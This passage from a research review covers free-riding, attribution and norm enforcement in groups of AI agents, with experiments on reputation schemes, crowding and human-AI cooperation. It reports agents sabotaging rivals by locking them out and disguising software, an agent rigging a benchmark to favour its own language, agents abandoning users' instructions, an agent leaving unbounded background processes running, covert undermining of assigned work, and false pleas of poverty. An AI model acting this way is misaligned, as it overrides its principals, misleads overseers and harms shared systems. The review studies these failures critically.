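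An accuser with three valid reports and three false ones has a reputation of 5/9 (0.56) under equal weighting and 5/24 (0.21) under escalating penalties. Triggering a check takes two reports from accusers with this record under equal weighting and four under escalating penalties. To get back to a reputation of 2/3, the accuser needs a total of 6 valid reports under equal weighting and 36 under escalating penalties.

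Escalating penalties are meant to stop agents from using honest reports to offset false ones. An agent that files 300 reports, starting with the valid ones, can include 100 false reports under equal weighting without its score falling below 2/3. Under escalating penalties, it can include only 9.

Escalation eventually hurts honest agents too. If the checker rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls back to 2/3 after 20 reports and to 0.36 after 100. A system that runs for much longer than 15 rounds would have to let old rejections expire, just as a group with graduated fines has to let old flags expire.

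### Which schemes worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each scheme by plotting the share of rule-breakers it removed against the share of rule-followers it removed by mistake. They compared the area under that curve with the area that random removal would produce, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The table gives the scores, averaged over eight runs, for the fine-tuned agents and for those openly instructed to abuse reports.

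| Setting | Remove at once | Check first | Remove mistaken accusers | Reputation, equal weighting | Reputation, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Social media, open abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, open abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
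| Fishery, open abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports first did better than removing agents immediately in all 12 settings, although in the fishery with open abuse the difference was too small to show after rounding. The escalating scheme ranked first or second in 11 settings. In 8 settings it also needed less work from the checker than checking every report, because reports from discredited agents often triggered no check.

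Removing mistaken accusers worked best in five settings, including all three with open abuse. This scheme soon removes agents that file many false reports. But it did worse than chance with the fine-tuned chatbots, because it punishes honest mistakes and the checker's errors as severely as lies. If the checker wrongly rejects one valid report in ten, an honest agent that files one report a round has only a 21% chance of surviving 15 rounds, while an agent that never reports anyone does not face this risk. An operator that does not know what kind of abuse to expect would do better with the escalating scheme.

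Small differences between the scores mean little. When the researchers repeated the escalating scheme with four runs instead of eight, its score for chatbots told to win at all costs fell from 3.93 to 3.13. They also used the repeat runs to compare penalty factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A factor of 3 scored best in six of nine settings, and a factor of 1 did not score best in any.

**Dependence on a judge.** Language models judged the agents at two points in this experiment. The checker was a very small model, chosen because it is cheap to run on every report. After each simulation, a larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged which agents had broken the rules, and the scores depend on its verdicts. A more expensive judge that used GPT-5.4 agreed with it on 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment. GPT-5-mini missed 20–24% of the agents that the more expensive judge flagged. Both judges are language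 models, so their agreement does not rule out shared errors. The checker also reads the accuser's reason, so a persuasive liar could influence it. Ye and Steinhardt did not test deliberate attacks on the checker.

The scores measure how well a scheme sorts agents, not whether the threat of removal deters bad agents. By the deterrence inequality, deterrence also depends on how much they gain by breaking the rules. Reporting is voluntary, so an agent can leave it to others, which is second-order free-riding. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring every agent to occasionally review another agent chosen at random, or giving a small bonus for accurate reports.

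### Measuring contributions to joint work

A checker can read an advert or count a catch because each belongs to one agent. When several agents write a report or a program together, the group sees the result but not each agent's part in it. Contribution attribution means estimating how much each agent added. Most methods do this by comparing what different combinations of the agents achieve.

An agent's leave-one-out score is the full team's result minus the result of the team without that agent. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is also based on smaller teams. It is how much the result improves when the agent joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

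Suppose agents A and B can each earn the full 100 points alone, and agent C adds nothing. Removing any one of them leaves the result at 100, so all three get a leave-one-out score of zero. The Shapley calculation uses all six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
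| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** | **0** |

Shapley values always add up to the team's total, give interchangeable agents equal shares, and give nothing to an agent that never improves a result. Leave-one-out scores can give too little credit or too much. If either A or B alone can earn the full 100 points, both have a leave-one-out score of zero, and an operator that dismissed every agent with that score would lose all 100 points. If the job needs both agents, each has a leave-one-out score of 100, which makes 200 points of credit for a result worth 100. The Shapley values are 50 each in both cases.

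Shapley values take more computation. For a team of five, the operator has to test all 31 possible teams, compared with 6 for leave-one-out scores. For a team of twelve, the numbers are 4,095 and 13. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a method for training teams of language models, therefore approximates Shapley values by masking one agent's work at a time, and uses the resulting loss in accuracy as part of that agent's training reward. For an agent that carries out tasks, this loss is a leave-one-out score, so it would reward neither A nor B for doing the job in the example above.

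In practice, the two scores often rank agents in a similar order. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on planning, office work, web research and programming. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how the researchers removed or changed an agent. Leave-one-out scores used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. On the office tasks, however, the correlation was only 0.10–0.50. Two agents on that team had the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain, much as with A and B.

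### How removing an agent changes the verdict

Both scores depend on what it means to take an agent away. Lu and colleagues tried four methods:

- They deleted the agent and ran the team again.
- They asked a language model to predict the result without the agent.
- They kept the agent's role but had a different model perform it.
- They kept the model but improved its instructions.

Deleting agents gives most of the credit to those the team cannot run without. In teams with an orchestrator, which assigns tasks and assembles the answer, deleting it may stop the work even if it did little more than pass messages. When the researchers instead replaced the model filling a role, the role remained and the credit was spread more evenly. Neither test directly measures effort, because deletion measures how much the team depends on a role and replacement measures how much it matters which model fills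 it.

Asking a model to predict the result took little compute but was unreliable. On the planning tasks, 30–52% of the predictions were wrong, usually because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed. These errors made the missing agent look more dispensable than it was. Using a more capable model as the judge did not consistently improve accuracy.

Whether an agent appears to contribute also depends on the measure used. In a team of agents that answers medical questions, Lu and colleagues found that the agents' ranking by diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by ethical reasoning. Replacing the model behind the specialist agent slightly lowered accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement.

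These tests are still useful when the operator is considering the change being tested. On the office tasks, the researchers deleted the agent whose removal had seemed most beneficial, then gave the team new tasks. The team's success rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, and it used 26.5% fewer tokens.

Reruns can also mislead because the remaining agents may behave differently when one is missing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by tracing the final answer back through the record of a single run. A language model identifies which earlier statements each part of the answer relied on and which agents supplied them. If one agent's statement is enough to support the answer, another agent gets no credit for repeating it. The method then divides the credit by the Shapley rule.

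In a team of three agents answering medical questions, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every team, and its rankings were close to the full test's (correlation 0.81). However, the method measures how much an agent's work is used, not how important the agent is. Jiang and colleagues found agents that supplied little of the final content but whose failure did great damage. A safety checker that rarely finds a problem could be one of them.

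### Tracing a failure to an agent

Failure attribution looks for the agent and the step that caused a run to fail, whereas contribution scores describe what a team achieved. Researchers often test it on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which experts have marked the cause. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the failure, looking for errors that spread or loops in which agents made no progress. A language model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

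Who&When records only what agents wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that also includes the instructions and messages each agent received.

| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 runs of a hand-designed team | Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| | A model reads the whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% |
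| | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 runs of automatically assembled teams | Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| | A model reads the whole log at once | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| | Full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The best methods identify the wrong agent in a quarter to a third of cases. An operator that punished on this evidence alone would punish many innocent agents. The TraceElephant results also assume the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record falls to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

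Some of the errors reflect disagreement about what makes an agent responsible. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is responsible, because its error is the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. Chen and colleagues' expert annotators followed one set of instructions, yet their initial agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, so tests that accept only one culprit understate how well language models do this task.

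**Asking the agents.** Agents may know things that an outside judge misses. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had each agent review its own part in a failed run, write an assessment and vote privately on the cause. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and one planted fault, all running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the votes identified the culprit in 85.3% of runs, compared with 53.9% for a single judge using the same model.

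When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, accuracy fell to about 36%. One data feed contained results dated in the future, an obvious fault that had not caused the failure. Most agents mentioned it, and after reading the assessments many added the analyst who used that feed to their list of suspects. Letting the agents question one another raised accuracy only to 66.7%. Copies of one model can therefore help identify the source of a failure if they have seen different information and vote before sharing their assessments. On the shorter Who&When logs, sharing assessments made no significant difference.

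The fault closest to covert free-riding was the hardest to find. One agent was supposed to argue for an investment but undermined the case for it while appearing to do its job. Agents that held a discussion identified this fault in only 3 of 51 runs across three models, and the single judge almost never did.

Identifying a misbehaving agent does not by itself repair the work. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) placed four agents in a simulated kitchen where they cooked and talked at the same time. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave in about 30% of its actions. Its teammates named it in 88–97% of those episodes, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

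Output recovered clearly when the agent promised one task and did another, but not when it left ingredients in inconvenient places. Teammates named the culprit and described the problem in the same message in 61% of episodes with the agent that broke its promises and 31% with the agent that misplaced ingredients. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery needs both details together. But a problem that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around, so the comparison does not show that better messages caused the recovery.

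In nearly half of the corrective messages about the promise-breaker, the speaker said it would do something itself, often to cover for the promise-breaker. This keeps the team making soup but lets a free-rider benefit from other agents' work. Telling agents to look harder for whoever was causing problems reduced the number of soups by 37.5% in teams where nobody misbehaved.

### Idle, incapable or redundant

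An agent that adds nothing to a result may be free-riding, unable to do the job, or doing work that another agent duplicates. Its leave-one-out score can be zero in all three cases, so an operator needs further evidence to tell them apart.

| Agent | Work in its log | Result when it does the job alone | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Little or none | Good | A reason to contribute |
| Incapable | Often plenty, but of little use | Poor | A better model or clearer instructions |
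| Redundant | Plenty, but another agent does the same | Good | A different task, or removal |

Shapley values do not separate idle agents from redundant ones either, because they measure what an agent could contribute. Suppose that in the earlier example A did the whole job while B sat idle, but B would have done it if A had been absent. The tests of smaller teams give the same results as before, so B still gets 50 points of credit. The method of Jiang and colleagues would credit only A, because it uses the log of what each agent supplied in the actual run.

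*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found idle agents in pairs trained so that one agent planned and the other carried out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often submitted blank steps, and the pair got wrong answers. The researchers measured idleness by estimating how much each step changed the reasoning that followed. The imbalance between the two agents' influence was much greater than in untrained pairs built from the same model, so the training had probably made the agent idle rather than exposed a lack of ability. Low influence alone would be weaker evidence, since a correct step that repeats a partner's work may also change nothing.

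An agent that does less work in a group may not be exploiting the others. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea of social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in larger groups, to language models. It examines whether a model does less independent reasoning when it expects peers to be involved, even if they exchange no messages. The study treats the peers' authority as one influence, so a model may stop reasoning because it defers to its peers, not because it is leaving the work to them. The two causes call for different remedies.

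The simplest test is to vary who else is present. If an agent does the job well when its partner is absent and stops when the partner returns, it is able to contribute and is leaving the work to someone else. A backup agent with orders to stand by would behave the same way, so the operator also has to know what share of the work the agent was supposed to do. Inability probably doesn't explain why some models cleaned less in later trials of *OpenSocialJax*, since they had already shown that they could clean. An operator can also plant a check that only an agent doing the work would pass, such as marker words that expose unreviewed submissions.

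## Trials with AI agents on shared computers and in simulated towns

In most of the tests so far, agents chose from a short list of moves, such as how many tokens to contribute or whom to report. An agent that controls a computer can also write programs, and a program can send thousands of requests before anyone reads the log. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several trials in which the company's Claude models controlled computers.

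### A flooded job queue

In one trial, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that each tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

The incentives resemble a social dilemma. Suppose ten agents compete and each free slot goes to whoever asks next. If nine agents ask once a second and one asks 30 times a second, the fast one gets 77% of the slots. If the other nine all ask 30 times a second, an agent that asks once a second gets 0.4%. Each agent gains by asking more often, but if all ten ask 30 times a second, each gets the same share as if they had all asked once a second, and the system has to handle 30 times as many requests.

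Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it is unclear whether the flood reduced the number that got through. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on protocols, though it says this depends on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. A queue that gave every job a numbered place would remove the reason to keep asking, whether or not the agents agreed on a protocol.

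Anthropic attributes the flood to conformity rather than greed. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to act alike, even when they have many options. In an early version of another trial, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

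### How identical choices can exhaust a resource

Suppose 100 agents share a server that can run 60 jobs at once, and each agent submits a job in half of all rounds. The server receives 50 jobs a round on average. If the agents choose independently, more than 60 submit a job in about 2% of rounds. If they all react the same way to the same status page, either all 100 submit a job or none does, so the server is overloaded in half the rounds and idle in the rest. Each agent submits equally often in both cases, so no agent takes more than its share.

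Partial similarity also causes trouble. If N agents each submit with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then

variance of total requests = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

In the example, the standard deviation is 5 jobs when ρ is 0, 16.5 when ρ is 0.1, and 50 when ρ is 1. Even a small correlation has a large effect because the formula multiplies ρ by the number of other agents.

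Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, argue that language models overload shared systems because they reason alike about the same history. In their games, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could supply only one or two units. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, compared with 26–31% for agents that request at random at a rate matched to capacity.

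This is weak evidence of correlated choices, however. Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own payoffs, and the payoffs gave them an incentive to request more often than the random agents did. With three agents and one unit, selfish players who randomise independently in equilibrium would each make a request half the time and overload the resource in 50% of rounds. The comparison between larger and smaller models also did not control for other differences between the runs.

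Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a better test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it to either of two simulated servers. The larger server could take six jobs and the smaller one two. An outdated status report still listed the larger server as down, but every agent also saw a record of a job that had just succeeded there. The agents chose at the same time, and each was told only to complete its own job.

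Agents running four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to the larger server, which completed six jobs while three failed and the smaller server went unused. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average. When all nine agents choose the larger server, each has a two-thirds chance of success, but an agent that switched to the smaller server would be certain to succeed. Crowding therefore differs from free-riding, because an agent that joins the crowd lowers its own chances as well as the others'. A fine for crowding would strengthen an incentive to switch that the agents already had but did not act on.

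When Ezaki and colleagues told agents how many others were waiting, the crowding persisted in both models tested this way. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, helped in two of four models. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
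| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The conditions in the last two columns used the same set of numbers and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among the groups. GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose the larger server about equally often in both, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so the extra completed jobs came from agents in the same group making different choices, as the fishing agents labeled A0 to A4 did. If numbers alone don't help, an operator can add a rule for using them. When the rule matched each number to a server, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed an average of 7.5 jobs.

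Crowding wasted no capacity when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second round, because the larger server could then handle all the jobs.

A warning about crowding can cause crowding, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). Fifty copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 60 minutes if they split evenly and approached 100 if nearly all of them chose the same road. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents used the same road and trips took 95 minutes. Most agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently to avoid the expected rush to the other one, although any of them could have saved 69 minutes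 by switching alone. All-human groups that received the same message stayed near an even split.

The wording of shared information can have opposite effects on different models. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when the description was a numerical summary but not when it was a histogram. Under one setting, Claude agents did the reverse. An operator that changes a status page to spread out one model's requests may therefore cause another model's requests to bunch together.

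### Sharing a code repository

Similar choices cause a different problem when agents edit the same files, because their changes can conflict. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. They proposed changes through pull requests, which had to be merged to become part of the main program.

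Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the group merged and how much the agents shared code. An agent's code-sharing score is the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over the files it worked on, with more weight given to files it wrote more of. An agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another scores 0.32, and an agent that works only on files it wrote entirely itself scores zero.

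With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

Keeping to one's own files may be a convention, since an agent that edits a file someone else is working on risks a conflict that wastes its own work too. But the agents could also have each done this independently because they share a habit of starting new files. The trial did not test whether an agent would change its behaviour if the others began to edit shared files, which would distinguish a convention from a shared habit.

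The two measures also do not identify free-riders. Resolving conflicts benefits the whole group, and an agent can open many pull requests while leaving that work to others. Anthropic would have to record who did the merging to detect this. More sharing is not always better, since dividing a program into separate parts is often good practice. The finished games were poor whichever model built them, so the trial does not show which way of working produces better software.

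### Conflicting orders for one server

In another trial, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to translate the same program, which ran on a server they could all access, into a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

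All the models tested soon took the others' changes for deliberate interference. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals' by shutting down other agents' programs, blocking their access to the server and disguising their own software. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Force.** One agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent gave up and refused to continue.
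- **Truce.** All the agents agreed to stand down or on another way to settle the matter.
- **Not settled.** The conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated.

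The conflict came from the orders. At most one agent could succeed, so at least two had to fail, however well they behaved. No agent had been allotted a share of the server that it could exceed, and there was no established convention about whose version should run. Responsibility for the clash lies with whoever gave the orders, as it does when an operator orders an agent to keep every token.

The orders explain the sabotage less well, because they set a goal without telling any agent to lock out the others, and different models responded to them very differently. Whether the sabotage broke a norm depends partly on what the agents knew. An administrator might reasonably block an unknown program that is undoing their work, but blocking it is harder to defend once they learn that the other party is a colleague with its own orders. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access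 and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". If such remarks reflect what the agents took into account, some of them knew of a norm against locking out colleagues and considered breaking it anyway. The disguises are more ambiguous, since they also protected a program from being shut down automatically.

Agents can also exceed their authority when they agree to a truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other episodes, agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. This leaves the decision with the users who gave the conflicting instructions, who may have had reasons other than speed for choosing a language.

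Every episode used copies of one Claude model, so the results may not carry over to groups of different models. Repeating the trial with agents that knew one another's orders from the start would show how much of the sabotage happened because they mistook one another for intruders.

### Background programs that nobody stopped

An agent can also use up a shared machine without competing with anyone. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, each on its own virtual machine, with email, chat and a memory that lasted between conversations.

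One researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file that each check would alter. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly said that resources would be wasted and the programs would be hard to stop, but it left the existing two running. In another test, two agents instructed to reply to each other's messages did so for about an hour before stopping by themselves.

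Storage ran out in a similar way. Two agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher who was not their owner, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working. The agents had not told their owner about the growing storage use.

None of these agents gained anything from the resources they used, so calling them free-riders would be misleading. The outsiders who made the requests were using a machine the owner paid for, and the agents let them. Penalizing the agent's score would not address the source of the problem, but a storage quota for each outsider or a time limit on background programs would.

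Two other cases involved unwritten expectations. In the first, an agent agreed to keep an outsider's secret. When it could not delete the email containing the secret, it reset its own email setup with the outsider's approval. The agent lost access to the account it managed for its owner, but the email remained with the mail provider. In the second, the same agent named six researchers in a public post without asking them. When one of them objected, it apologised and said it should have asked for consent. The apology suggests that the agent could recognise the norm once someone pointed it out, much as models in *NormGym* learned more from a sanction than from watching.

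Shapira and colleagues looked for failures rather than measuring how often they occur, and their setup ignored the agent software's own security recommendations. The cases therefore show only that such failures can happen. The agents also behaved sensibly at times. For example, one agent that was asked to monitor its files until they stopped changing checked for about three minutes and then ended the task.

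### Simulated towns

The trials on shared computers lasted hours or, at most, two weeks with frequent human involvement. To see how groups of agents develop when left alone for longer, the company Emergence AI built simulated towns and ran them continuously for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the study in detail, and the company's announcement, also titled *Emergence World*, gives further figures.

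Each town had ten agents with different roles, such as engineer, conflict mediator or resource strategist. An agent died if its energy reached zero, and it needed credits to recharge. Agents started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. They could also give credits away or steal up to ten at a time. Any agent could propose a law, which needed 70% approval to pass.

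Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. In the table, crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. A false plea of poverty is a request for credits in which an agent claimed to have none when records showed it had some.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
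| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | 7 |

For the mixed town, Emergence AI gives 352 crimes and Akkil and colleagues give 237, without explaining the difference.

GPT-5-mini ranks close to Claude on crime count alone, but its agents never voted on a proposal and all died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to survive. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but their town had the most confirmed false pleas, which let an agent free-ride on its neighbours' generosity while keeping its own credits.

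Even so, the 18 false pleas do not show that Claude agents were especially dishonest. Akkil and colleagues counted each message separately, so one claim sent to five neighbours counted five times. The 18 pleas came from at most about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted much longer than the Grok town. Claude agents made about 1.2 false pleas a day, while Grok agents made about one a day before they died out.

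The study gives no usable evidence on hoarding. Akkil and colleagues list it among the prohibited acts, but the instructions they publish explicitly ban only violence, theft and arson, so agents had no clear limit to observe. The language model that searched the logs for violations found no hoarding in any town. The researchers say it could not detect hoarding reliably, so the absence of recorded cases does not mean that agents shared.

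The Claude agents legislated against free-riding on the first day by passing an "inaction tax", which would take credits from agents that did little. However, 98% of their votes across 58 proposals were in favour, and the study did not measure whether agents obeyed the laws they passed.

**Influence between models.** Emergence AI claims that safe agents can pick up bad habits from their neighbours. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. One of them committed all three on the tenth day, after a Gemini agent had burned down the Claude agent's home and twice burned the library. The Claude agent threatened the Gemini agent once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation, or an attempt at punishment, than like learning to steal for gain.

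Grok agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, so the two groups of Grok agents also had different mixes of roles. The mediator's role description listed physical confrontations among its methods, and the intelligence specialist's included the instruction to "take what you can". These descriptions probably increased conflict, but all five towns used the same roles, so the roles cannot explain the overall differences between the towns.

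Emergence AI ran each version of the town several times but published figures from only one run of each. It reports that the overall pattern was the same across runs. The ten agents in a town also influence one another, so they are not ten independent tests of a model. In the Grok town, one agent punched another early on the first day, the victim hit back, and within 90 minutes the conflict had spread to theft. Without the first punch, the town might have developed differently. The company used cheaper versions of most developers' models and says it draws no causal conclusions about them. It has released its prompts and logs, so other researchers can check the counts and repeat the runs.

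## Experiments with groups of people and AI agents

The simulated towns contained only AI agents, so no person had to decide whether a machine deserved fair treatment. When people share a resource with AI agents, cooperation also depends on how the people respond to the agents. Most experiments on these responses use bots, which are computer-controlled players that follow simple fixed rules.

### Three people and one bot

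Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play a public goods game online, in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds. Contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four players, so every player got 0.375 tokens for each token contributed. The researchers told 114 participants that the fourth player was human and 122 that it was an AI. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Participants saw the group's total after each round, but not individual contributions.

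Average contributions started at about 40–50 tokens in all six combinations of label and strategy and fell to about 30–40 by the last round. Groups with the always-contributing bot tended to contribute the most and groups with the matching bot the least, but the results largely overlapped. The table shows the estimated effect of each change, controlling for what the participant and the other players contributed in the previous round.

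| Change | Effect on a person's contribution, in tokens | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label instead of human label | −0.4 | −4.4 to 3.6 |
| Matching bot instead of always-contributing bot | −2.8 | −8.2 to 2.6 |
| Free-riding bot instead of always-contributing bot | +1.1 | −4.5 to 6.7 |

Participants afterwards played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of their old group, and the label also had no significant effect on their willingness to cooperate. They then rated how socially appropriate different contributions were on a four-point scale. Contributing nothing scored 1.3 and contributing 50 tokens scored 3.2, again with no significant difference between labels.

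A difference that is not significant may still exist, so Mutzner and colleagues also tested whether their data ruled out a label effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The data did, but there are reasons to treat this result with caution:

- The researchers had not registered this test in advance. Their limit of 5 tokens is 5% of the endowment, but about 12% of a typical contribution.
- The estimate holds the previous round's contributions fixed. If the AI label lowered contributions in every round, each drop would also reduce the next round's contributions. On the study's own estimates, the effect would build up to about 1.6 times its initial size, so a lasting shortfall of about 6 tokens is still possible.
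- Members of a group influence one another, but the analysis did not account for differences between groups. There were only about 80 groups, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.
- Nearly a fifth of participants doubted what they had been told about their group. Without them, the difference between labels was still not significant, but the estimate was less precise.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large label effect in groups like these, and weaker evidence against a small one.

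### Exploiting cooperative machines

Other experiments have found large differences. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) paired participants with a person or an AI agent for a single game. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position, and participants generally expected it to.

In the Trust game, one player can end the game with 30 points each or let the other player, the responder, decide. The responder then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for their partner. When the partner was human, 75% of responders shared the points, compared with 34% when the partner was an AI. Responders already knew that their partner had trusted them, so distrust cannot explain the difference.

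*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games in Japan with 600 people. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Game | Original study, human partner | Original study, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, responder | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
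| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% | – | – |

In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator beats that partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Participants cooperated about as often with the AI as with people, so they were apparently not trying to beat machines just for the sake of winning. In Reciprocity, the partner has already taken a risk that could bring it no extra reward. Most participants still took everything from an AI that had taken this risk, and they felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

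The Trust result is much stronger than the results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The differences in those two games were significant when the researchers tested for a difference in one direction, but they would have fallen just short of significance in the usual two-sided test.

In Japan, participants did not treat human and AI partners significantly differently in either game. Some exploitation may have gone undetected, but the difference in the two games combined was significantly smaller than in the United States. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans who did the same.

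People can also cooperate with AI agents and with other people at similar rates but have different motives for defecting. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated with people 52% of the time and with AI agents 49% of the time, a difference that was not significant. But those who defected against an AI were more likely to have expected their partner to cooperate than those who defected against a person.

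### Why the results differ

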